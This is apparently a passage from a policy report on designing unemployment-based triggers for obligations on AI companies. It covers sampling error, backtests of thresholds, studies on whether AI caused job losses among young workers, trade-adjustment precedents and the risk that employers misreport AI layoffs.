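The second finding gives little support for leaving AI policy to Congress's judgment. The study could compare the triggers with Congress's record on unemployment benefits, which Congress has extended in every recession for 40 years. But Congress has no similar record of restraining a technology because of job losses.

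The study also tested whether a Sahm rule should use state or national data. In about half the cases where the national rule fired, state unemployment rose by at least another point within six months, and it never fell. When the rule used each state's own rate, unemployment often stayed the same or fell afterward. Unreliable early state estimates were part of the problem. A trigger that covers a small group of workers has the same weakness.

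### How much of a change is noise

The unemployment rate comes from a sample of households, so it can move by chance even when actual unemployment hasn't changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* gives the example of September 2025, when the rate had to change by at least 0.21 points in a month for BLS to be 90 percent confident that the change was real. Between January 2024 and March 2026, only two monthly changes were large enough.

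The uncertainty in the rate itself follows from that figure. A 90 percent margin is 1.645 standard errors, and the standard error of a monthly change is about 1.10 times that of a single month's rate. That multiplier comes from an example for unemployed men in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018), so the result is approximate:

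1. Standard error of the monthly change: 0.21 / 1.645 = 0.128
2. Standard error of the rate: 0.128 / 1.10 = 0.116
3. Margin of error for the rate: 0.116 × 1.645 = 0.19 points

The true unemployment rate in October, reported as 4.1 percent, could therefore plausibly have been anything from 3.9 to 4.3 percent. The margin grows as unemployment rises. When unemployment is about 6 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin for a monthly change at about 0.3 points.

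A trigger that fires on any statistically significant monthly rise would also produce regular false alarms. At the 90 percent confidence level, chance alone produces a significant rise in about one month in 20. The St. Louis Fed recommends looking for a move of at least 0.3 points over three months, which is much stronger evidence of a real change.

#### Young workers in one occupation

The error is far larger for a small group. Suppose 500,000 people aged 20 to 24 are working in, or last worked in, one occupation that is highly exposed to AI, and their unemployment rate is 6 percent. The standard error grows as the group shrinks, roughly in proportion to the square root of the difference in size. It also depends on the unemployment rate, p:

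Group's standard error ≈ national standard error × √(national labor force / group) × √(group's p(100 − p) / national p(100 − p))

= 0.116 × √(170.7 million / 0.5 million) × √((6 × 94) / (4.1 × 95.9))

= 0.116 × 18.5 × 1.20

≈ 2.6 points

The 90 percent margin of error is 1.645 times the standard error, or about 4.2 points. If the measured rate is 6 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percent, so a jump from 6 to 9 percent might be sampling error. This calculation probably overstates the margin somewhat, because interviewing several people in the same household adds more error to the national rate than to the rate for a small, scattered group, but the margin would probably still be at least 3 points.

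Averaging a year of monthly data would help, but not as much as averaging 12 separate samples, because the survey interviews the same households for up to four months in a row. A trigger for a group this small would work better with payroll or tax records than with the household survey.

### Backtesting 5.5 percent for two quarters

A backtest applies a proposed rule to past data to see when it would have triggered. Senator Schatz's proposed threshold, unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters, is simple enough to test against the national series, which begins in 1948.

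The test below uses quarterly averages of the monthly unemployment rate, rounded to one decimal place. The rule is on in any quarter when that quarter's average and the previous quarter's are both above 5.5 percent.

| When the rule would have been on | Quarters | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 1949 to Q2 1950 | 4 | Recession as businesses cut their stocks of goods |
| Q3 1954 | 1 | Recession after the Korean War |
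| Q2 1958 to Q1 1959 | 4 | Recession with tight credit and falling investment |
| Q1 1961 to Q1 1962 | 5 | Recession of 1960–61 |
| Q2 1963 | 1 | Incomplete recovery from that recession |
| Q1 1971 to Q3 1972 | 7 | Recession of 1969–70, after interest rates rose |
| Q4 1974 to Q1 1988 | 54 | Oil shocks, three recessions, and high interest rates to bring down inflation |
| Q4 1990 to Q4 1994 | 17 | Recession of 1990–91 and a slow recovery |
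| Q3 to Q4 1995 | 2 | Slower growth, without a recession |
| Q2 2002 to Q2 2004 | 9 | Collapse of technology shares and a weak recovery |
| Q4 2008 to Q4 2014 | 25 | Housing crash and financial crisis |
| Q3 2020 to Q2 2021 | 4 | Pandemic |

The rule would have been on for 133 of the 315 quarters through September 2026, or 42 percent. AI caused none of these episodes, so if the rule had restricted AI companies, every one would have been a false alarm, including one that lasted more than 13 years. Most of the episodes would have been reasonable times to lengthen unemployment benefits, if the rule had done only that.

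The rule would also have been slow. Ten of the 12 periods began during or soon after a recession, and in six of those the recession was over by the end of the second quarter. In 2008 the rule would have needed data through December, a year after the recession began, while the Sahm rule would have needed data only through February.

Rounding also keeps the 1961 and 1963 periods separate. In two quarters of 1962 the average was about 5.53 percent, which rounds to 5.5 and so does not count as above the threshold. Without rounding, there would be a single period from late 1960 to mid-1963.

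### Testing for a miss

A backtest cannot show whether the rule would catch mass displacement by AI, because it has never happened. A drafter can instead apply the rule to a scenario. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes four scenarios, as illustrations and not predictions.

In the paper's third scenario, AI makes the economy more productive and new jobs appear, but many workers lose their jobs and struggle to find others. Unemployment ends up 1 percentage point higher than it would otherwise have been, and labor force participation 1 point lower. According to the paper, this would reduce the number of workers by 2 percent, which would be more than 3 million people today.

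The latest published unemployment rate, for November 2026, was 4.0 percent. A 1-point increase would bring it to 5.0 percent, which would not trigger the rule. About 850,000 more people would then have to become unemployed for the rate to reach even 5.5 percent.

Whether a given amount of displacement triggers the obligation depends heavily on how healthy the economy was beforehand. Unemployment a year earlier was first published as 4.6 percent (Calculated Risk, 2025, *November Employment Report*). Adding the same percentage point to that figure gives 5.6 percent, which would trigger the rule if it lasted for two quarters.

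The rule also does not account for the fall in participation. The participation rate was 61.8 percent in November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). If it fell to 60.8 percent while unemployment rose to 5.0 percent, the share of adults with jobs would drop from 59.3 to 57.8 percent. A trigger based on that share would register a fall of about 1.5 points, compared with a rise of about 1 point in the unemployment rate.

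In the fourth scenario, unemployment gradually rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4, while all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Unemployment would then be 6.0 percent, which is high enough to trigger the rule, but the trigger might take a long time to come. If the 2 points were spread evenly over ten years, the rate would take seven and a half years to reach 5.5 percent, and the rule would trigger two quarters later.

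### Level, rise or gap

The Sahm rule would catch some of what a fixed level misses. If AI added 1 point to unemployment over a year, the three-month average would be half a point above its low after about seven months. But the rule measures from the low of the past 12 months, which rises along with unemployment, so a steady increase of less than about half a point a year never triggers it. It would miss a rise of 2 points over ten years, which is 0.2 points a year. Dynan and colleagues assume that job losses in both scenarios come at a moderate pace, so this kind of miss is a serious possibility.

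A fixed level, by contrast, will eventually catch a slow rise, but the right level may change from one decade to the next. Unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent throughout the late 1970s even while the economy was growing. Payroll thresholds can go out of date too. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that average growth of 47,000 jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising in late 2026, because net immigration was close to zero. A threshold set during a period of faster population growth would have triggered a warning at that rate.

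A third kind of trigger compares unemployment among workers in AI-exposed occupations with unemployment among everyone else. An ordinary recession tends to raise both rates, so the gap between them should change less than either one, although some recessions hit office workers or builders especially hard.

The sampling error is manageable if the groups are large. Suppose the most exposed occupations contain a third of the labor force, and both groups have an unemployment rate of about 4 percent. Scaling the national error as before gives standard errors of 0.20 points for the exposed third and 0.14 for everyone else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* explains how to combine them for two groups that do not overlap:

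Standard error of the gap = √(0.20² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.25 points

The 90 percent margin of error for the gap is about 0.4 points. A trigger would have to be based on whether the gap had widened, which requires comparing the gap at two dates. BLS advises leaving at least 17 months between them so that the samples don't share any households. For a change over the latest two years, the margin of error rises to about 0.6 points.

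With a threshold of 0.6 points, this trigger could catch the third scenario. If the whole extra point of unemployment fell on the exposed third, their rate would rise by 3 points and nobody else's would change. The gap would still widen by 0.6 points if only about 47 percent of it fell on them.

| Rule | Recession that began in December 2007 | Summer 2024 | AI adds 1 point over a year | AI adds 2 points over ten years |
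|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5.5% for two quarters | Fires with December 2008 data | Does not fire | Does not fire | Fires after about eight years |
| Sahm rule | Fires with February 2008 data | Fires | Fires after about seven months | Does not fire |
| Gap widens by 0.6 points in two years | Not tested | Not tested | Fires if the exposed third suffers about half the added unemployment or more | Fires if the exposed third suffers at least two-thirds of it |

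The last two columns start from 4.0 percent and leave out sampling error and other changes in the economy. A trigger based on the gap would also need a persistence rule, since chance alone will sometimes push the gap past a threshold equal to the margin of error.

The gap also has weaknesses that the other two rules don't have. Someone has to decide which occupations are exposed, and a new scoring method could move millions of workers from one group to the other. Graduates who never get a first job belong to neither group. If displaced office workers take jobs in shops and warehouses and push other people out of work, unemployment will rise in the comparison group and the gap will narrow even as AI's effects spread.

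## Separating AI from other causes of job loss

A trigger based on the gap between AI-exposed and other occupations works only if AI is the main reason the gap widens. Since 2022, other factors could have widened it. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. A tax change the same year stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of research and software development. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen consider both as possible reasons for weak hiring of young office workers, along with technology companies' over-hiring during the pandemic, outsourcing and remote work. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025), reporting on research from Yale and Brookings, adds tariffs, immigration policy and the number of college graduates.

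Almost any of these causes could explain why a 23-year-old couldn't find a programming job in 2023. Researchers can't observe what the past four years would have been like without AI, so they compare groups of workers or companies. Much of their disagreement comes from comparing different groups.

### Young workers in payroll records

In the August 2026 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, through June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

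Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. The study's main figure is how far the exposed occupations have fallen behind:

Shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

The 19 percent shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs comes mainly from weaker hiring, not from workers losing their jobs. Young people left these jobs less often after 2022 than before. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent.

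The economists then tested other explanations. The table uses the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Before any adjustment, this gap was 17.9 percentage points.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Adjust for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates | Gap of 17.8 points | The measure of that response predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods |
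| Technology over-hiring and the tax change | Leave out computer occupations, then technology companies | Little change | The tax change also covered research outside technology |
| Remote work and outsourcing | Adjust for how easily people can do each job remotely | Gap of 15.2 to 17.3 points | Another study, using online professional profiles, finds that remote work explains much more |
| Weaker education during the pandemic | Adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation | Gap of 9.1 points | The adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect |

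Education is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate of AI's effect and leaves it only weakly significant. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared for office work, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's true effect. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect.

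Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. Reversing the boom accounts for about 13 of those 30 points, leaving about 17 to explain. The decline continued for more than three years after those gains were gone, including a period when interest rates were falling.

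The best evidence that AI explains part of the decline is that the decline varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data to distinguish occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude from those where people work alongside it. Young people's employment fell more in occupations with more delegation, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Working alongside Claude had no such association with job losses. The decline was also steepest in states with the highest use of Claude. Neither interest rates nor poor schooling would obviously produce these patterns.

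The more serious objection to using ADP data for a national trigger is that ADP's clients are not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and caution against applying the size of the decline to the whole economy.

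### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

Studies based on the government's household survey disagree about whether weaker hiring has raised unemployment.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, built a measure called observed exposure, based on what people already use AI for. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it at work often enough. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with the AI gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Observed exposure can be much lower than theoretical exposure. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent.

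The economists compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no observed exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Their method could detect only differences of roughly one percentage point or more. If only the exposed quarter were affected, a rise of one point in that group would add just 0.25 points to the national unemployment rate, so the comparison is more sensitive than the national rate.

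The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 14 percent since 2022, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Some of those who were not hired may have stayed in other jobs or returned to school.

The main weakness is that the unexposed comparison group differs from the exposed group in more than its exposure to AI. It includes cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, while the exposed group earns 47 percent more on average and has far more graduates. When the pandemic closed restaurants, unemployment rose much more in the unexposed group. Another recession like that could hide an effect of AI on the exposed group.

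*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found instead that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater exposure to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. People in these occupations weren't losing their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

Kaymak's results may conflict with Anthropic's partly because Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI can do, while Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory rank them by what people use it for. Anthropic's test could also miss a real rise of half a point. The conflict with the Dallas Fed's Atkinson and Yamco is more direct, because they found that unemployed young people from exposed occupations had no more trouble finding work than anyone else. Their data ended in September 2025 and their result concerned workers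 aged 20 to 24, so a later slowdown or a different age group might explain the difference.

#### The graduates of 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studied a group that a hiring freeze should affect early. It compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with graduates in the previous four summers, older graduates, and young people without a degree. None of the comparisons showed a significant rise in unemployment. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

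This can be consistent with the payroll results. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a home health aide counts as employed in the household survey, but the payroll data include one fewer young programmer. Comparing 2026 with the previous four summers could also understate a decline that had been building since 2023.

Fairlie and Wu report that the unemployment rate for young graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than during the rest of the year. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reported a rate of 5.6 percent for new graduates in early 2026. A 7 percent threshold with no seasonal adjustment could therefore trigger a commitment in an ordinary June.

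#### The Yale Budget Lab

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains the reasoning behind the lab's first report, which is that large-scale automation by AI should reduce the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. The researchers found that the labor market was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 14, 2026 update also found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

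The main objection is that such a broad measure can hide a severe problem in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs covered by Stanford's payroll dashboard in November 2022, and about 57 percent of workers that age were in the more exposed occupations. An 11 percent fall in young workers' jobs in those occupations removes only about 0.5 percent of all employment (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11). Growth among older workers in the same occupations could easily offset that loss, so Yale's finding of stability is compatible with a large decline among young workers.

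### Companies that use AI and companies that don't

Exposure studies can't rule out that an occupation shrank mainly at companies that don't use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could check this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, to official records of pay and hours through December 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between two groups. If earnings rise 5 percent for people who use chatbots and 4 percent for similar people who don't, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. Humlum and Vestergaard found effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out any average effect larger than 2 percent.

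Young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations fell in Denmark much as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the decline to AI.

The study's data stop in December 2024, and AI has since become much more capable. The comparison is also imperfect, because even at workplaces that did nothing to encourage chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them on the job. And if a company that adopts AI wins customers from a rival, the rival may stop hiring. The study would then show job losses at the company without AI, even though AI had caused them.

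Two newer studies also complicate the US findings. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reported that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment was not significantly different at companies that used AI intensively. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used job postings and employment records from 41 countries. It found that the junior share of the workforce fell at foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI, mainly because senior employment grew.

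The junior share of employment can fall simply because senior hiring rises, which matters for any trigger based on that share. If a company with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires 20 more senior people, the junior share drops from 40 to 33 percent, although no junior employee has left.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make the same comparison between companies because ADP's records are anonymous. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, Humlum has suggested requiring AI companies to disclose usage by industry and type of company. The AI companies already collect this information, so disclosure would cost less than new surveys of employers.

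### Would a trigger based on these studies have fired?

Suppose a law in force since 2023 had used one of these measures as its indicator. The levels below are illustrative, and the dates are when a regulator could have seen the result.

| Indicator | Level that fires the trigger | Result | Date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: young workers' shortfall | 10% | Fires | August 2025 |
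| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: gap between top and bottom fifths, adjusted for education | 10 points | Does not fire (9.1 points) | August 2026 |
| Anthropic: unemployment gap | 1 point | Does not fire | March 2026 |
| Anthropic: young people's job starts | Any significant fall | Barely fires | March 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard: earnings of AI users | 2% fall | Does not fire | March 2026 |
| Fairlie and Wu: graduates' summer unemployment | Any significant rise | Does not fire | September 2026 |
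| Yale Budget Lab: link between AI use and employment | Any clear link | Does not fire | October 2026 |
| Kaymak: unemployment in exposed occupations | Any larger rise than elsewhere | Fires | November 2026 |

The payroll trigger could have fired earlier if somebody had calculated the shortfall every month, but perhaps not because of AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that the decline started immediately after ChatGPT's release, before companies had worked out how to use it commercially. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab partly agrees. With the broadest set of adjustments, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier part. A trigger that used the unadjusted figure and a low threshold might have fired because of those other causes.

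A regulator would also have had trouble tracking the payroll figure. The first version of the study, using data through July 2025, put the decline at 13 percent after adjusting for shocks to individual companies. In November, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16 percent with the same adjustment. The 19 percent in the 2026 version comes from a simpler comparison without the adjustment, which would have given 15 percent in July 2025. The adjusted estimates had also been sensitive to improvements in the economists' data processing.

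Researchers are right to improve their methods, but a law that referred only to "the Stanford figure" would invite a dispute over which figure it meant. The law should specify the formula, the exposure scores and the adjustments, and how officials may update them.

Mistakes are another reason not to act on a new result immediately. On March 8, Anthropic corrected a chart of job starts that had swapped the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups, according to TechInformed. Anyone relying on the original chart would have been wrong about which group's hiring had slowed.

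### Requiring proof: Trade Adjustment Assistance

A policy could require officials to establish that AI caused job losses before anyone receives help or faces a duty. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, took this approach for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. According to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student, workers had to show that a specific factor, such as competing imports or production moving abroad, had contributed to their job loss. Those who qualified could receive longer unemployment benefits, training, and help with job searches and relocation. The program also offered health insurance tax credits and income support for older workers.

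Workers applied as a group, through a petition filed by several of them, their union, their employer or the state. Department of Labor investigators then decided whether the group qualified. For layoffs attributed to imports, the Trade Act of 1974 required imports to have "contributed importantly", meaning that they had to be an important cause but not necessarily the largest. Once investigators had approved the group, each worker still had to apply to the state for benefits.

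The 1962 law had set a much stricter test. Trade concessions had to be the main reason for the increase in imports, and the imports had to be the main reason for the job losses. No workers qualified until 1969.

Nobody knows exactly how many eligible workers the program missed, because people who never petitioned left no record. *The China Syndrome*, a 2013 study of Chinese imports by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, gives some idea of the scale. In areas facing more import competition, federal disability payments rose over 30 times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance. Many people who needed support evidently got it elsewhere or not at all. Dunn notes that critics also considered the benefits inadequate and too late. Congress let the program expire in June 2022, and only workers with approved petitions still receive help.

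An AI version would be harder to run. An investigator can ask a furniture maker's customers whether they switched to imported chairs. But if an insurance company buys an AI system, loses a large client, and leaves ten jobs unfilled when people retire, even an honest manager might not know how many of those jobs AI eliminated. Chicago Policy Review warns that employers could judge such cases inconsistently. A graduate the company would otherwise have hired couldn't petition at all, having never lost a job there.

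Requiring proof of cause still has some advantages. It directs limited money to the people the law is meant to help. It could also identify workers who need to change occupations, whereas someone laid off in an ordinary recession may return to similar work. Before Trade Adjustment Assistance expired, Senator Gary Peters proposed extending it to workers displaced by automation.

Dunn suggests the simpler approach of enrolling workers automatically when their employer gives official notice of a mass layoff. Workers would not have to file their own petitions, but this would not help people affected by a hiring freeze.

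### Ignoring the cause: unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance agencies consider why a worker left an employer, and generally exclude people who quit without good reason, but they don't determine whether AI, imports or interest rates eliminated the job.

The Argument favors helping all unemployed workers rather than only those displaced by AI, saying "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Nobody knows which workers AI will affect most, and expert predictions have been wrong before. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiology jobs have since become more popular than ever, so a special fund for displaced radiologists would have helped the wrong people. Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center also want Congress to expand programs for all unemployed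 workers, whether or not AI took their jobs.

Ignoring the cause of job loss would remove one barrier, but most people who have never worked would still not qualify. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* points out that very little is known about how well the system would serve workers displaced by AI. The lab has not yet reported results from its own study of the question.

### Why duties on AI companies need stronger evidence

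The case for providing benefits regardless of what caused a job loss is strong, because a person without a paycheck needs money either way. The case for ignoring cause is weaker when imposing duties on AI companies, especially if those duties are justified on the grounds that the companies caused the harm.

Most increases in unemployment will probably have causes other than AI. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects significant disruption from AI but thinks recessions and the business cycle will remain the main driver of unemployment. Suppose he is right, and AI is the main cause in only two of the next ten cases where unemployment passes a trigger's threshold. A trigger based on unemployment alone would activate the commitments in the other eight cases too.

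A trigger that extends unemployment benefits helps people without work in all ten cases, but one that requires AI developers to slow down restrains them in eight cases for a problem they mostly didn't cause. By the formula for weighing errors, the slowdown requirement is justified only if failing to act when AI is responsible would do more than four times as much harm as slowing AI down needlessly.

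The duty a trigger imposes also has to address the problem. Extra benefits help a carpenter through a housing slump, but delaying an AI model wouldn't restart homebuilding and might worsen the slump by reducing investment. Cause matters just as much if the trigger treats job losses as evidence of what AI can do, since losses caused by high interest rates aren't evidence of a model's abilities.

The best argument against requiring proof that AI caused job losses is that such proof may never arrive. Anthropic's economists note that researchers still dispute how many jobs Chinese imports destroyed and have reached opposing conclusions about industrial robots. If a law's duties took effect only once economists agreed about AI, those duties could go unused for years while workers were being displaced.

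The evidence required should therefore depend on the duty being triggered. Reporting usage data or repeating some safety tests is a comparatively light burden, so a rise in unemployment from any cause could reasonably trigger it. A tax that rises with unemployment is harder to justify in an ordinary recession, although it does raise money for people who need it. For limits on deployment or development, a drafter could require that unemployment rise more in exposed occupations, that the difference remain after adjusting for interest rates and education, and that job losses be larger at companies that use AI or at the rivals losing business to them. This standard would be demanding but would not require certainty. The evidence published by late 2026 would not have met it, because adjusting for education halved the American estimate and the Danish and French studies found no larger losses at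 companies that used AI.

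## Guarding against manipulation

Proof that AI caused a job loss often has to come from the employer, because few other people know why a position disappeared. Employers may have reasons to blame AI or to avoid mentioning it, and those reasons would grow stronger if a tax or a limit on AI depended on what they reported. AI companies and governments could also influence the data used for a trigger.

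### The count of AI layoffs

The best-known figure for AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reasons employers gave. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 through November, or 21 percent of the total.

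Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count reflects employers' stated reasons and does not independently measure what caused each cut. The count also includes plans that may take years to carry out. For example, Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Some of those jobs may disappear through retirement, and the company could change its plans.

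AI's share of announced job cuts rose from 5 percent in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21 percent a year later. The 2025 total was unusually high because it included 293,753 cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Job Cut Report November 2025* (2025) attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting program. Without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 would have been about 6 percent, so it still more than tripled. Employers may have automated more jobs or become more willing to attribute cuts to AI.

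The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. They had blamed it for only about 8,700 in the previous three months combined. A trigger set at 10,000 cuts a month would have fired in November but in none of those three months.

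It is also unclear what counts as an AI layoff. *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI layoffs, gives two examples. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut 40 percent of its staff and said AI tools allowed smaller teams to do the work. Oracle laid off 30,000 people worldwide to help pay for AI infrastructure. Both cuts involved AI, but Oracle's was a budget decision that didn't depend on whether AI could do the workers' jobs.

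The committee also cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, 59 percent of whom admitted emphasizing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders." The survey suggests that the Challenger count overstates AI's part in the cuts employers announce. It doesn't show that most of these explanations were false, since an employer can emphasize AI without inventing its role.

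### What employers tell the state

Employers seem to give state governments a different account. Under New York's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, companies with at least 50 employees must give 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Dunn explains that the rule covers layoffs of a third of the workforce, or of at least 250 people at one site. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

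More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The article leaves open whether AI caused no mass layoffs in New York or employers failed to report the ones it caused.

A rough calculation supports the second explanation. Suppose automation of any kind contributed to one in 50 of these companies' layoffs. If the cases were independent, the chance that none of the 160 companies had such a layoff would be 0.98^160, or about 4 percent. So either automation contributed to very few mass layoffs, which is possible, or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

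Some employers may have misunderstood the question. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." New York never amended the law itself to mention AI, so employers may not know whether they must answer, what "automation" includes, or whether a minor contribution from it counts.

Two other states have gone further and written disclosure into law, and a federal bill would require more detail.

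| Where | What employers must disclose | Required link to AI or automation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Whether technology played a part, and which technology | "Contributed to" the layoffs | On the form since March 2025 |
| Connecticut | Whether the layoffs are linked to AI or other technological change | "Related to" its use | In force since October 1, 2026 |
| California (SB 951) | Number and type of jobs, tasks that AI will take over, type of AI system | Caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" | Signed in September; applies from 2027 |
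| Federal (S. 3108) | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Employer's own count of AI's effects | In Senate committee since November 2025 |

Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) gives the Connecticut wording, and GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the California law.

Differences in wording affect which layoffs count as AI-related. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims handlers, 20 because of AI and 80 because it lost a client. It should tick New York's box and report the layoffs under Connecticut's rule, but in California it could argue that AI was not a substantial cause. An earlier draft of the California bill applied only to layoffs that AI caused "in whole," which would have excluded almost any company with a second reason for cutting staff.

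S. 3108, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would produce the most useful data of the four because employers would have to report jobs left unfilled. Reports would be due within 30 days of each quarter's end, and BillTrack50 notes that the results would appear on the BLS website. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) describes a later rulemaking that would weigh factors such as workforce size, revenue and industry, and would have to protect companies' proprietary information. Employers would supply the figures themselves, so publishing them on an official site would not make them more accurate.

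New York may also require more disclosure. Under a bill described in Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*, companies with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies would have to estimate each year how many employees AI had displaced. The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

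### When a duty depends on the report

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. An employer that ticks New York's box today risks some bad publicity. If ticking it also led to a tax, the employer would have a financial reason to find another explanation.

Legislators have proposed taxes of this kind. Mississippi considered charging employers up to $10,000 for each position displaced by AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. A company that cut 400 positions would owe up to $4 million if it blamed AI and nothing if it blamed a reorganization. California's civil penalty for failing to give a proper layoff notice is at most $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days. Employers that give no notice can also owe back pay, but SB 951 adds no separate penalty for naming the wrong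 cause.

A reward would encourage employers to over-report AI use. New Jersey's proposed AI Workforce Transition Act would give up to $750,000 in tax credits to employers that keep their headcount while adopting AI, so some might start calling ordinary software AI. The same bill would give workers displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and require their employers to give 90 days' notice or risk a penalty of up to $3,000 per worker. Employers would therefore often want to leave AI out of the notice, even though workers would want it mentioned.

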